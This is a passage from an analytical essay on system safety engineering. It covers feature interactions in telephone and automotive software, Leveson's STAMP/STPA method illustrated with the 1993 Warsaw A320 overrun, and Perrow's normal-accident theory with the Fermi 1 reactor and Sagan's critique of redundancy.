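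After a decade of workshops on feature interaction, some researchers gave the "pessimistic" assessment that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". They added that this was too simple, since formal methods had greatly improved researchers' understanding of the problem, and engineers at Lucent had used a model checker on parts of a commercial product. They also suspected that companies had managed well enough by handling interactions pragmatically during design. That approach was acceptable for telephone companies because most of their failures only annoyed people.

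### Features that share brakes and steering

A driver at motorway speed cannot escape a feature conflict the way a caller can by hanging up. Car features can also conflict physically. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the speed, lane keeping steers, and collision avoidance brakes, all without waiting for the driver. Two features may send different commands to the same actuator, such as the brakes. Commands to different actuators can also be dangerous in combination, as when one feature opens the throttle while another turns the wheels sharply and the car rolls over.

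Car makers buy much of their software from suppliers and assemble it, as they have long done with parts. Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, reported that a premium car had about 270 software functions that a driver or passenger would recognise, which makes 36,315 pairs. The car maker often receives only a description of the software's external behaviour. At General Motors, she saw experts meet to list the combinations they thought might be dangerous, but this method can't guarantee a complete list. Failure mode and effects analysis doesn't complete the list either, because it starts from a part that fails, and a combination can be dangerous even when every feature is working.

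In some respects cars are easier to analyse than telephone networks. The maker knows which features a car has when it leaves the factory, each car runs one copy of each feature, and there are few actuators. Juarez Dominguez took advantage of these facts when she used a model checker to search for conflicts between features. She designed seven features herself, intending them to resemble industrial ones, and ran them in pairs. She wrote general rules about commands rather than a separate property for each feature. For example, two features must never request braking forces more than 30 units apart, and no feature may request more than 30 units of throttle while another requests more than 40 units of braking.

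She made 22 checks for conflicting commands to the same actuator, and four found a conflict. She made another 27 for commands to different actuators, and again four found one. Some pairs went through several checks. Seven features make only 21 pairs, and six of those had at least one conflict:

| Features | Conflict |
|---|---|
| Cruise control and collision avoidance | One opens the throttle while the other brakes |
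| Cruise control and lane guide | One opens the throttle while the other steers |
| Cruise control and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Different throttle commands; one opens the throttle while the other brakes |
| Collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Hard against soft braking; one brakes while the other opens the throttle |
| Lane guide and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steering in opposite directions |
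| Parking-space centring and emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steering in opposite directions |

Emergency-vehicle avoidance, which pulls the car over to let an ambulance pass, appears in four of the six pairs. It commands all three actuators, so it has more chances to conflict with another feature.

The counts depend on thresholds that Juarez Dominguez chose herself, though she thought industry experts should set them. Her rule for throttle and steering flags any steering to one side while the throttle request is above 40 units, even though drivers often accelerate safely out of a bend. The models also lacked the rules a real car would have for settling conflicts. Her figures therefore measure how often separately designed features issue commands that need reconciling, rather than how often cars crash.

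With only seven features, the program took about three seconds to show that collision avoidance and emergency-vehicle avoidance could request different braking forces. When searching for all the distinct sequences of events that lead to this conflict, it found 44 in 158 hours, but parts of the search ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes. Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues judged in *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software using Lightweight Analysis* that methods that run the software were unlikely to scale to cars with hundreds of features, and they looked for warning signs in the code instead.

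### Failures that remained after engineers had set priorities

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues studied a system whose engineers had already tried to resolve conflicts between its features. IEE, a Luxembourg company, had built a partial self-driving system with four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An *integration component* received all their commands and decided which ones to send to the actuators. The engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for this component, which gave the researchers two systems to test.

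The researchers connected each system to a driving simulator and searched for situations that led to failures. Each test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a road sign, and the thickness of the fog. The search program scored each test by how close it came to a failure. A test scored between 2 and 3 if it didn't reach the rule under examination, and between 1 and 2 if it reached the rule but the rule didn't override a feature's command with a less safe one. It scored between 0 and 1 if such an override happened without breaking a safety requirement, and 0 if a requirement was also broken. The program then combined and altered the most promising tests, and repeated the process for 12 hours.

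A test revealed an interaction failure if the whole system broke a safety requirement, such as avoiding pedestrians, that the responsible feature met when it ran alone in the same situation. Over 20 runs, the search found an average of 5.9 such failures in one system and 7.2 in the other. A search that aimed only to exercise every branch of the integration component did so, but found an average of just 0.4 and 1.8. Engineers can therefore run every branch of their conflict rules and still miss most of the situations where the rules fail.

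The researchers showed IEE's experts four of the failures, chosen at random. The experts agreed that interactions had caused all four, said they hadn't known about them, and found ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that competent engineers overlook interactions even among four features. We can't tell from the averages how many failures remained unfound, and several failures may have come from one bad rule. The simulated roads were also much simpler than real ones. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and Nejati went on to automate the repair of such rules in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020).

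### Settling conflicts on the road

Cars usually resolve conflicts between features with a fixed priority, but a priority chosen by looking at one conflict can be unsafe in another. Suppose a model checker finds that collision avoidance can request hard braking while emergency-vehicle avoidance requests soft braking. An engineer might sensibly give priority to collision avoidance, since hard braking is safer when a crash is imminent. Juarez Dominguez pointed out that the same rule is unsafe when emergency-vehicle avoidance requests the harder braking. If it requests moderate braking while collision avoidance requests gentle braking, the car brakes gently.

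Priorities may also need to change with the surroundings. In an example from Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, a traffic light is turning from orange to red. Cruise control commands acceleration because the car ahead has accelerated, while sign recognition commands braking. Braking is right if the car can stop safely, but that depends on its speed, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind. A fixed ranking would sometimes be wrong, whichever feature came first.

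The integration component can also combine the features' commands instead of choosing one feature. Suppose collision avoidance requests 20% braking and emergency-vehicle avoidance requests 50%. Prioritizing collision avoidance gives 20%, averaging gives 35%, and taking the stronger command gives 50%. Taking the stronger command fixes the problem of braking too gently, but may cause a collision from behind. An average can be worse than either command. If lane guide steers one way and emergency-vehicle avoidance steers the other, their average is straight ahead, so the car neither returns to its lane nor clears the road.

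Another method is to relax what the features require. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) expresses requirements as formulas with limits and time intervals that a program can adjust. If one feature must reach a target within five seconds and a conflict makes that impossible, the program might allow seven. Engineers set how far the program may relax each requirement, and the program relaxes it only as much as it needs to. This avoids ignoring one feature completely, but it relies on the engineers to know how much safety margin they can give up.

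Recent research extends the problem beyond the features in a newly built car. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of computer-controlled machines, attributes many of their failures to unforeseen interactions rather than a single flaw. It adds that parts wear, settings drift and updates can interact unexpectedly, so engineers need to keep monitoring a machine after analysing its design. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses assume-guarantee contracts to trace a broken system-level guarantee to the component responsible. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests several self-driving cars together and counts collisions, speeding and the distinct kinds of interaction the tests produce. Even if a car maker resolved every conflict inside its own cars, it would still have to consider how they behave around other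 companies' cars.

### Dependence on written properties

A model checker can report only violations of properties that somebody has written, and small differences in wording matter. When Bob forwards Alice's call to Carol, the combined system satisfies the call-screening property "the network refuses the call when Alice dials a listed number", because Alice dialled Bob, so the checker reports no interaction. If the property is instead "Alice is never connected to a listed number", the checker finds the problem. An engineer who hadn't thought about forwarding could easily write the first version.

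General rules reduce this dependence. Juarez Dominguez's rules about actuators apply to any feature that brakes or steers, and some telephone researchers looked for faults that are bad in any system, such as two features each waiting for the other. Calder and colleagues thought this approach might be better at finding interactions nobody had predicted. But some harmful interactions break no general rule. In one of Zave's examples, Bob emails Alice through a service that hides his identity, then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. When Alice writes to his anonymous address, the service forwards her message to his real one, and the automatic reply from that address reveals who he is. Both features work, neither blocks the other, and their commands don't conflict. To find this interaction in advance, somebody would have had to specify that Alice must not learn Bob's real address,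 and nobody has written properties of that kind for the parts of a trained neural network.

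## The case for treating safety as control of the whole system

No specification for the anonymous email service or the automatic reply required keeping Bob's address from Alice. An engineer would have to derive that requirement from what Bob stood to lose. Supporters of the system-theoretic view likewise start with every system by listing the losses people want to avoid. They then work out which states of the whole system could lead to those losses, and ask who or what keeps the system out of those states.

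The view's best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson of MIT, who co-authored the study in which separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalled that by about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed the analyses' assumption that accidents come from failing components. She proposed an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control.

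### Safety and reliability

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a single valve, but can't call the valve safe without knowing what plant it is in and what the other parts do. Leveson therefore calls safety an *emergent property*, one that arises from how parts interact and that no part has alone.

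The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

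Leveson's main example of an accident without a failed component comes from a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything in the plant went wrong. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part met its specification, which shows that reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe.

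Leveson also holds that reliability is not necessary for safety. A railway signal that often sticks at red is unreliable, but it delays trains rather than making them collide. Leveson is right that reliability and safety differ, but this argument depends on the system having a safe state to fall back on. A train can stop and wait, whereas an aircraft in flight needs enough working engines and control surfaces to reach a runway, so its safety requires some reliability.

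A supporter of the decomposition view could reply that the reactor's software merely lacked a requirement, which Leveson herself states, to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Both sides would give programmers that requirement, but they disagree about how engineers should find it. Leveson argues that older methods look for failures and so miss hazards that arise when everything works. This is a fair criticism of failure mode analysis, but less fair to aircraft certification, which starts from what the aircraft must do rather than from broken parts.

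### Controllers and what they know

The basic idea in STAMP is the *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must always satisfy, such as reactor pressure staying below some limit. Each constraint needs something to enforce it, which Leveson calls a *controller*. This may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. A controller needs a goal, some way to affect the thing it controls, some way to observe it, and a *process model*. The process model is the controller's information about the current state of what it controls and how that state can change. A thermostat's process model may be one or two numbers, while a pilot's is a mental picture of the aircraft and its automation.

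Feedback keeps a controller's process model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or misleading, the controller may issue a command that would be right if the model were accurate but is dangerous in the real situation. Leveson thinks accidents in which no component failed most often happen this way.

Controllers also control one another. In Leveson's *hierarchical control structure*, legislators set rules for regulators, regulators for companies, and managers for operators, who give commands to machines. Information about the results should travel back up. She draws one such hierarchy for the people who develop a system and another for those who operate it, because the operators need to know what the developers assumed.

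Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a restatement published in April 2026, applies this to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid level in a nearby vessel rose too high, an automatic safeguard closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. Although the safeguards worked as designed, the pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

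Leveson looks beyond the vent, further up the hierarchy, and asks why everyone thought the reaction was impossible. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell installations. At Moerdijk, the operators had written the start-up instructions themselves without the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Redesigning the vent would have fixed none of these problems, and they could have contributed to another accident.

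Hazards can also go uncontrolled when each controller expects another to handle them. Leveson describes a steelworks where a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. The furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it.

Leveson contrasts STAMP with the usual practice of explaining an accident as a chain of events. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, asked to fly towards a radio beacon named Rozo. The pilot typed R into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between these undisputed events, ranging from the pilot skipping a check to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator who blames only the pilot will recommend that pilots take more care, but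 the charts and the computer will still use different codes for the same beacon.

This is a good reason to investigate widely, but it doesn't show that STAMP is correct. Almost any accident can be explained as inadequate control after it has happened, so the model's fit with past accidents is weak evidence for it. A better test is whether engineers who use it find hazards before anyone is hurt.

### The Warsaw landing

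They would use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. An accident in which the braking devices worked as designed illustrates its four steps.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind along the flight path, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones followed nine seconds and 755 metres later.

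During those nine seconds, the aircraft's logic kept two braking devices locked: the ground spoilers, which stop the wings from lifting, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both sides. The spoilers required either that or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override the lock. The pilot also tried the wheel brakes, but these depended on wheel speed and began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels came down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment about 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

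Each precaution made sense by itself. The extra speed protected the aircraft from windshear, the bank kept it from drifting sideways, and the lock kept the braking devices from deploying in flight, which can be disastrous. Together they delayed the braking, because at the higher speed the wings still carried much of the weight, the bank brought one side of the aircraft down first, and the lock did not release until both sides were down.

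### STPA in four steps

An analyst begins by listing losses and the hazards that lead to them. At Warsaw, the losses would be deaths and the destruction of the aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing, and another is that its braking devices deploy in flight. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint. The aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a certain time of landing, and its spoilers and reversers must stay locked during flight. Leveson and Thomas advise listing about seven to ten hazards, without mentioning particular parts, so that the analyst doesn't settle on a cause too early.

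The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For Warsaw the drawing would include the braking logic, the pilots, the control tower and the weather office, and above them the airline and the manufacturer. It would also record each controller's process model. The commission's findings show how far three of these were from reality:

| Controller | Process model | Actual state | Reason for the difference |
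|---|---|---|---|
| Braking logic | Aircraft in flight | Right wheels on the runway | Too little weight on the left shock absorber |
| Pilots | Both sets of main wheels down | Only the right set down | The right wheels' bounce felt like a full landing |
| Control tower | Wind from the right and slightly ahead | Tailwind of about 18 knots | Weather data arrived late |

A cockpit display gave the pilots better information about the wind than the tower had. It showed a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, but the pilots did not act on this information.

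In the third step, the analyst goes through every command in the drawing and asks when it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of *unsafe control action*. Applied to the command that deploys the reversers, they look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The logic keeps the reversers locked although the aircraft has landed |
| The controller gives the command | The logic deploys the reversers in flight |
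| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reversers deploy nine seconds after the first wheels touch |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The reversers close before the aircraft has slowed enough |

Every entry must state the circumstances, because a command that was always dangerous would have no place in the design.

Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to the *loss scenarios*, the ways it could come about. The logic could register flight while the aircraft is on the runway because a switch has broken, because the wings are still holding up too much of the weight, or because the aircraft is leaning to one side. The analyst also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as a command to brake when the wheels are sliding on water. Failure mode analysis would cover the broken switch, but it has no obvious place for a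 working switch whose signal is misleading.

Leveson and Thomas include both wet runways and crosswinds in their example of an automatic brake that fails to detect a touchdown. The example shows that STPA leads engineers to ask the right question, but not that it would have predicted the Warsaw accident, because they wrote it 25 years afterward.

The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An analyst using STPA would take that proposal back to the third step and see that a crew able to override the lock on the runway may also be able to override it in the air. STPA identifies this conflict but doesn't determine which risk is larger.

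### How much the lock mattered

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, noted that much internet discussion of aircraft accidents was qualitative, and argued that numbers are needed to judge whether a computer's behaviour mattered. The commission blamed the crew's decisions first and the aircraft's design second. Its table of recorded speeds allows a rough check.

From the moment the left wheels touched until the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, when it was moving at 87 metres per second, it would have needed

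87² ÷ (2 × 1.9) ≈ 2,000 metres

to stop, and it had 2,030. Now keep the nine-second delay, but suppose the aircraft was moving 20 knots more slowly when the left wheels came down. It would then have needed about 1,240 metres and had 1,275.

Either change alone might just have kept the aircraft on the runway, but both margins are too small to rely on, particularly as the tyres lost grip near the end. Still, the lock and the speed seem to have mattered about equally, which supports Leveson's advice not to look for a single cause. It also supports Leyman, because the control structure alone could not have shown how much each one mattered.

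### Comparisons with older methods

In an early comparison with fault tree analysis, Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to TCAS II, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. She chose it partly because MITRE, a research organisation, had already prepared a fault tree for the FAA that she considered first-rate. She judged her own analysis more comprehensive and complete. The fault tree was a fair benchmark, but Leveson invented STPA, carried out the STPA analysis and also decided which method was better.

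Later claims were stronger. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson described the causes that STPA identifies as a superset of those that other techniques identify. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every evaluation STPA had found all the scenarios found by older methods, including fault trees and failure mode analysis, and many more, at much lower cost. They gave no counts with this claim and referred readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

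STPA may not always find everything the older methods do. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. Engineers look for these when they go through an aircraft zone by zone, as the FAA recommends. The smoke from the LEAP-1B engine is a borderline case, because the oil reached the cabin through an air duct and not through any command. An STPA analyst could have found the problem by asking what the load reduction device does to the engine's air, but a diagram of commands and feedback would not have pointed to the oil.

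By 2026 Leveson was more cautious, at least about chemical plants. She wrote that researchers had done very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP, the industry's standard method. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant and considers deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. She thought many published comparisons used very simple systems or compared HAZOP experts with people new to STPA.

The study she considered best, from 2022, examined a unit that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had carried out a HAZOP before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design lacked a requirement to cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down. The HAZOP team had not identified this. A separate team of experienced STPA analysts then studied the same unit, using only information from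 before it opened and without knowing about the fire. They anticipated the causes and the corrective actions, with less than half the people and less than half the time the HAZOP team had.

This is much better evidence than the TCAS comparison, because the STPA team did not know about the incident, and the incident showed what the analysis needed to find. It still has serious weaknesses. HAZOP had already missed the problem before the STPA team started, so it could not win on the most important test. No second HAZOP team tried the same task, and fresh analysts might have noticed the missing cut-off with either method. Leveson's account does not give the number of STPA findings to compare with the 436 actions. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to have co-written the study, so the comparison was probably not independent. The evidence is also limited to one success at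 one plant.

The evidence for older methods is not much stronger. *An STPA Primer* points out that few of them have been scientifically evaluated, although engineers have relied on them for over 50 years. Airlines' safety record is some evidence for the methods used in aircraft certification, but STPA is now widely used in aviation too, so it will become harder to tell how much each contributes to that record.

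### Objections and replies

STPA depends heavily on the analyst. Two people could draw different control structures for the same aircraft and think of different circumstances in which a command is dangerous. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient, as with most techniques. The steps also overlap, so an analyst who wrongly labels a command as feedback in the second step should meet the same problem again in the fourth. These replies are reasonable, but if supporters can attribute every poor result to inexperience, no result will count against STPA. Researchers should therefore set the standard of competence before a comparison begins.

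Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they reject the idea that software and people fail at random the way metal parts do. They cite lithium-ion batteries on an aircraft. The manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A false number can be worse than none, but engineers still have to choose between designs that are each dangerous in different circumstances. Airbus could not decide whether to add an override without some idea of how often crews would need it on the ground and how often they would misuse it in the air. STPA can list such cases, but engineers would need another method to estimate their probabilities.

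STPA also gives analysts no clear point at which they have finished. Leveson criticised event chains for a similar problem, since investigators choose where to stop. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either absent or present, and if present it can have the wrong timing or duration. But an analyst who knows that a command can come too late may not think of a fast landing in a shifting wind on a wet runway. The handbook's list of reasons for a missed touchdown ends with "Etc." *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. It should make omissions easier to see, but no format can guarantee that somebody thinks of every circumstance.

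A long list of scenarios then has to be prioritised. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking each finding by the loss it could lead to. This separates threats to life from threats to customer satisfaction, but on an airliner many findings could lead to loss of life and would rank equally. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, adds optional extensions to the method and names the Risk Priority Number as one of its subjects. That number comes from failure mode analysis and usually multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Engineers who use it would reintroduce likelihood, in a rougher form than a fault tree does.

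### A trial that could settle the question

Finding more hazards may not prevent more accidents, because the extra hazards might never have hurt anyone, or a team might fail to persuade designers to act on the hazards that matter. To learn whether STPA prevents accidents, researchers would have to assign it to teams at random and count the accidents.

Chemical plants would suit such a trial better than airliners. Companies could randomly assign each new processing unit to STPA or HAZOP. Both groups would get the same number of hours, and all analysts would have passed a test agreed in advance. Investigators would record serious incidents over the next five years without knowing which method each unit had received. The researchers would count every unit in the group it was assigned to, even if its analysis went badly, because a method that teams often misuse will prevent fewer accidents in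 practice.

The trial would have to be large. If 10% of units had a serious incident within five years and STPA cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 430 units in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Airliners have one fatal crash in about 3 million flights, so detecting a halving of that rate would take roughly 150 million flights in each group. The actual number would be higher, because flights by the same type of aircraft share one design and are not independent tests of the method.

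A cheaper trial could at least compare how well the methods find flaws. An independent panel would collect designs whose flaws later came to light in service. It would include flaws the original analysts caught as well as ones they missed, which would correct the main weakness of the fertiliser study. Each team would receive a design and a method at random, without knowing the design's history, and several teams would use each method on each design. The panel would then count the real flaws each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. If STPA teams did clearly better, the larger trial would be worth its cost.

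## The case that added safeguards make some accidents unavoidable

Finding more hazards prevents accidents only if engineers can control those hazards, and the sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems they can't. Engineers usually respond to danger by adding warnings and safeguards. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that these also make the system more complicated and may create new kinds of accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are very rare.

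### Complexity and coupling

Perrow classified systems by two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*. On an assembly line, parts affect one another in a planned and visible order, so a fault in the middle doesn't unexpectedly disturb a machine near the end. Perrow called such systems linear. In a complex system, parts also affect one another outside the planned order, in ways that operators can't see or quickly understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can disturb the earlier one. *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article by Perrow, lists other sources of complexity, including equipment packed close together and instruments that measure things only indirectly.

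The other property is *coupling*, which is tight when the system has little slack. In a tightly coupled system, the process can't pause, its steps must follow one order, and the only backups are those the designers provided. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
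|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anybody works out what is happening. Perrow called this a *system accident*. By contrast, engineers can understand why a dam fails even if they may be unable to stop it, and a university has time to recover from its many surprises. Perrow thought that most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are ordinary component failures that people could have prevented.

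Such systems are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because the response must be fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But because the systems are complex, only the operators near the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of failures, so they need the freedom to use their own judgement. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both at once.

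### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when over half of a reactor core melted. He counted four failures, and thought operators would have easily handled any one of them on its own. Three had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, a light meant to show whether a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, as they were trained to, which made matters worse. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong.

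A safeguard must be connected to a system to protect it, and that connection also lets it do harm. Like a new feature in a telephone network, it could interact with every existing part of the system. Most of those interactions will never matter, but the safeguard can break, act at the wrong time or mislead the operators, and its designers probably thought mainly about the danger it guards against.

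### The loose plate at Fermi 1

Engineers at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan added a safeguard against the effects of a meltdown, and it caused a partial one. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom and flowing up through the fuel. According to *Selected SFR Operating Experience*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training course, an advisory committee in 1956 was not satisfied that the reactor's container would hold if melted fuel collected and restarted the chain reaction. In 1959 the builders therefore added six zirconium plates beneath the core to split up any molten fuel. Each plate was about a millimetre thick, and three screws held it to a cone that guided the sodium upwards.

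In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly appeared to be 20 to 25% hotter than that leaving others, and in August 40 to 47% hotter, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The staff thought the temperature sensors might be faulty, so they moved four assemblies to check and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, with the reactor at about 15% power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. The reactor released no abnormal radiation outside the plant and restarted three years and nine months later, according to NRC's *Fermi*.

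Engineers took nearly a year to find a piece of metal lying beneath the core, and until January 1968 to identify it as one of the plates, as Costello (1968) recorded in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*. Tests reasonably confirmed that it could have blocked enough sodium to melt the two assemblies. Costello reported that when the engineers removed it that March, circular marks suggested that the flow had pressed it against the holes under the fuel. In November they drained the vessel and found that a second plate had come loose. Costello (1969) thought this plate was more likely to have caused the blockage because it had a broader flat surface. Later calculations and experiments suggested that the blockage had stopped about 97% of the flow to the two assemblies, according to Lochbaum (2013) in *Meltdown Proof*.

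Fermi 1 is good evidence that a safeguard can open a new path to an accident, but weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. The temperature readings gave the staff months of warning, so the failure did not spread too fast for anyone to understand. Lochbaum thought that reviewers could have prevented it by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. In failure mode analysis, engineers ask that kind of question about every part. Engineers later decided that the plates were unnecessary and simply did not replace them. In December 1969 the advisory committee agreed that the reactor could run again without undue risk (Hanauer, 1969).

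Simple arithmetic shows when a safeguard is worth adding. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the event it guards against, *e* the fraction of those events it would stop, and *q* the yearly probability that it causes an accident itself. It reduces the number of accidents only if

*p* × *e* > *q*.

Suppose fuel would collect and restart the reaction once in 10,000 years, the plates would prevent this half the time, and a plate would come loose and block the sodium once in 1,000 years. The plates would then cause 20 accidents for each one they prevented. They could still be worthwhile if a breached container would do more than 20 times as much harm as a blockage. But according to Lochbaum, engineers later concluded that the plates were meant for a complete loss of coolant flow that was impossible. If they were right, *p* was zero and the plates could only add risk.

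Perrow's argument holds only if, in the systems he thought hopeless, every further safeguard that might make the system acceptably safe fails this test, and a list of bad safeguards can't establish that.

### Why backups can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended Perrow's argument to redundancy, the use of backups in case something fails. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might reduce security, and gave three possible reasons.

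One problem with backups is *common-mode error*, which includes common-cause failures and cases in which one backup disables the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs. Extra security guards may themselves be a danger. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help thieves, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 100 has about a 10% chance.

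Another is *shirking*, in which people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose one careful inspector misses 10% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 35%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone.

The last is *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Dulac and colleagues think NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because its joints had a second rubber seal. The first seal's failure led to the second's, and the shuttle was lost.

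Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is coherent, but its results depend on what the programmer assumed about guards. Real backups can be well worth having even when they work less well than expected. Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs would have cut failures about 19-fold, although the programs shared many mistakes. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to limit the number of backups and to check where the limit should be.

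### Organisations that seemed to escape

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters. They observed two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. In their *high reliability theory*, the good results come from constant training, learning from near misses, leaders who prioritise safety alongside performance, and plenty of redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer oversees them.

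The carriers also seem to be a counterexample to Perrow's doubts about management. They have a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If many organisations could combine central and local control this way, accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems might not be inevitable.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are the wrong ones to study. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how sectors affect one another, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. Both systems are loosely coupled, so their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory. The high reliability researchers themselves wrote that the people they studied knew almost everything technical about their work, which would be impossible in a system Perrow would call complex. The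 sailor's authority extends only to stopping a landing. Local initiative can be dangerous when decisions interact. Before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the ferry's designers, the harbour's managers and the people who planned the sailings did not know how their decisions affected one another's.
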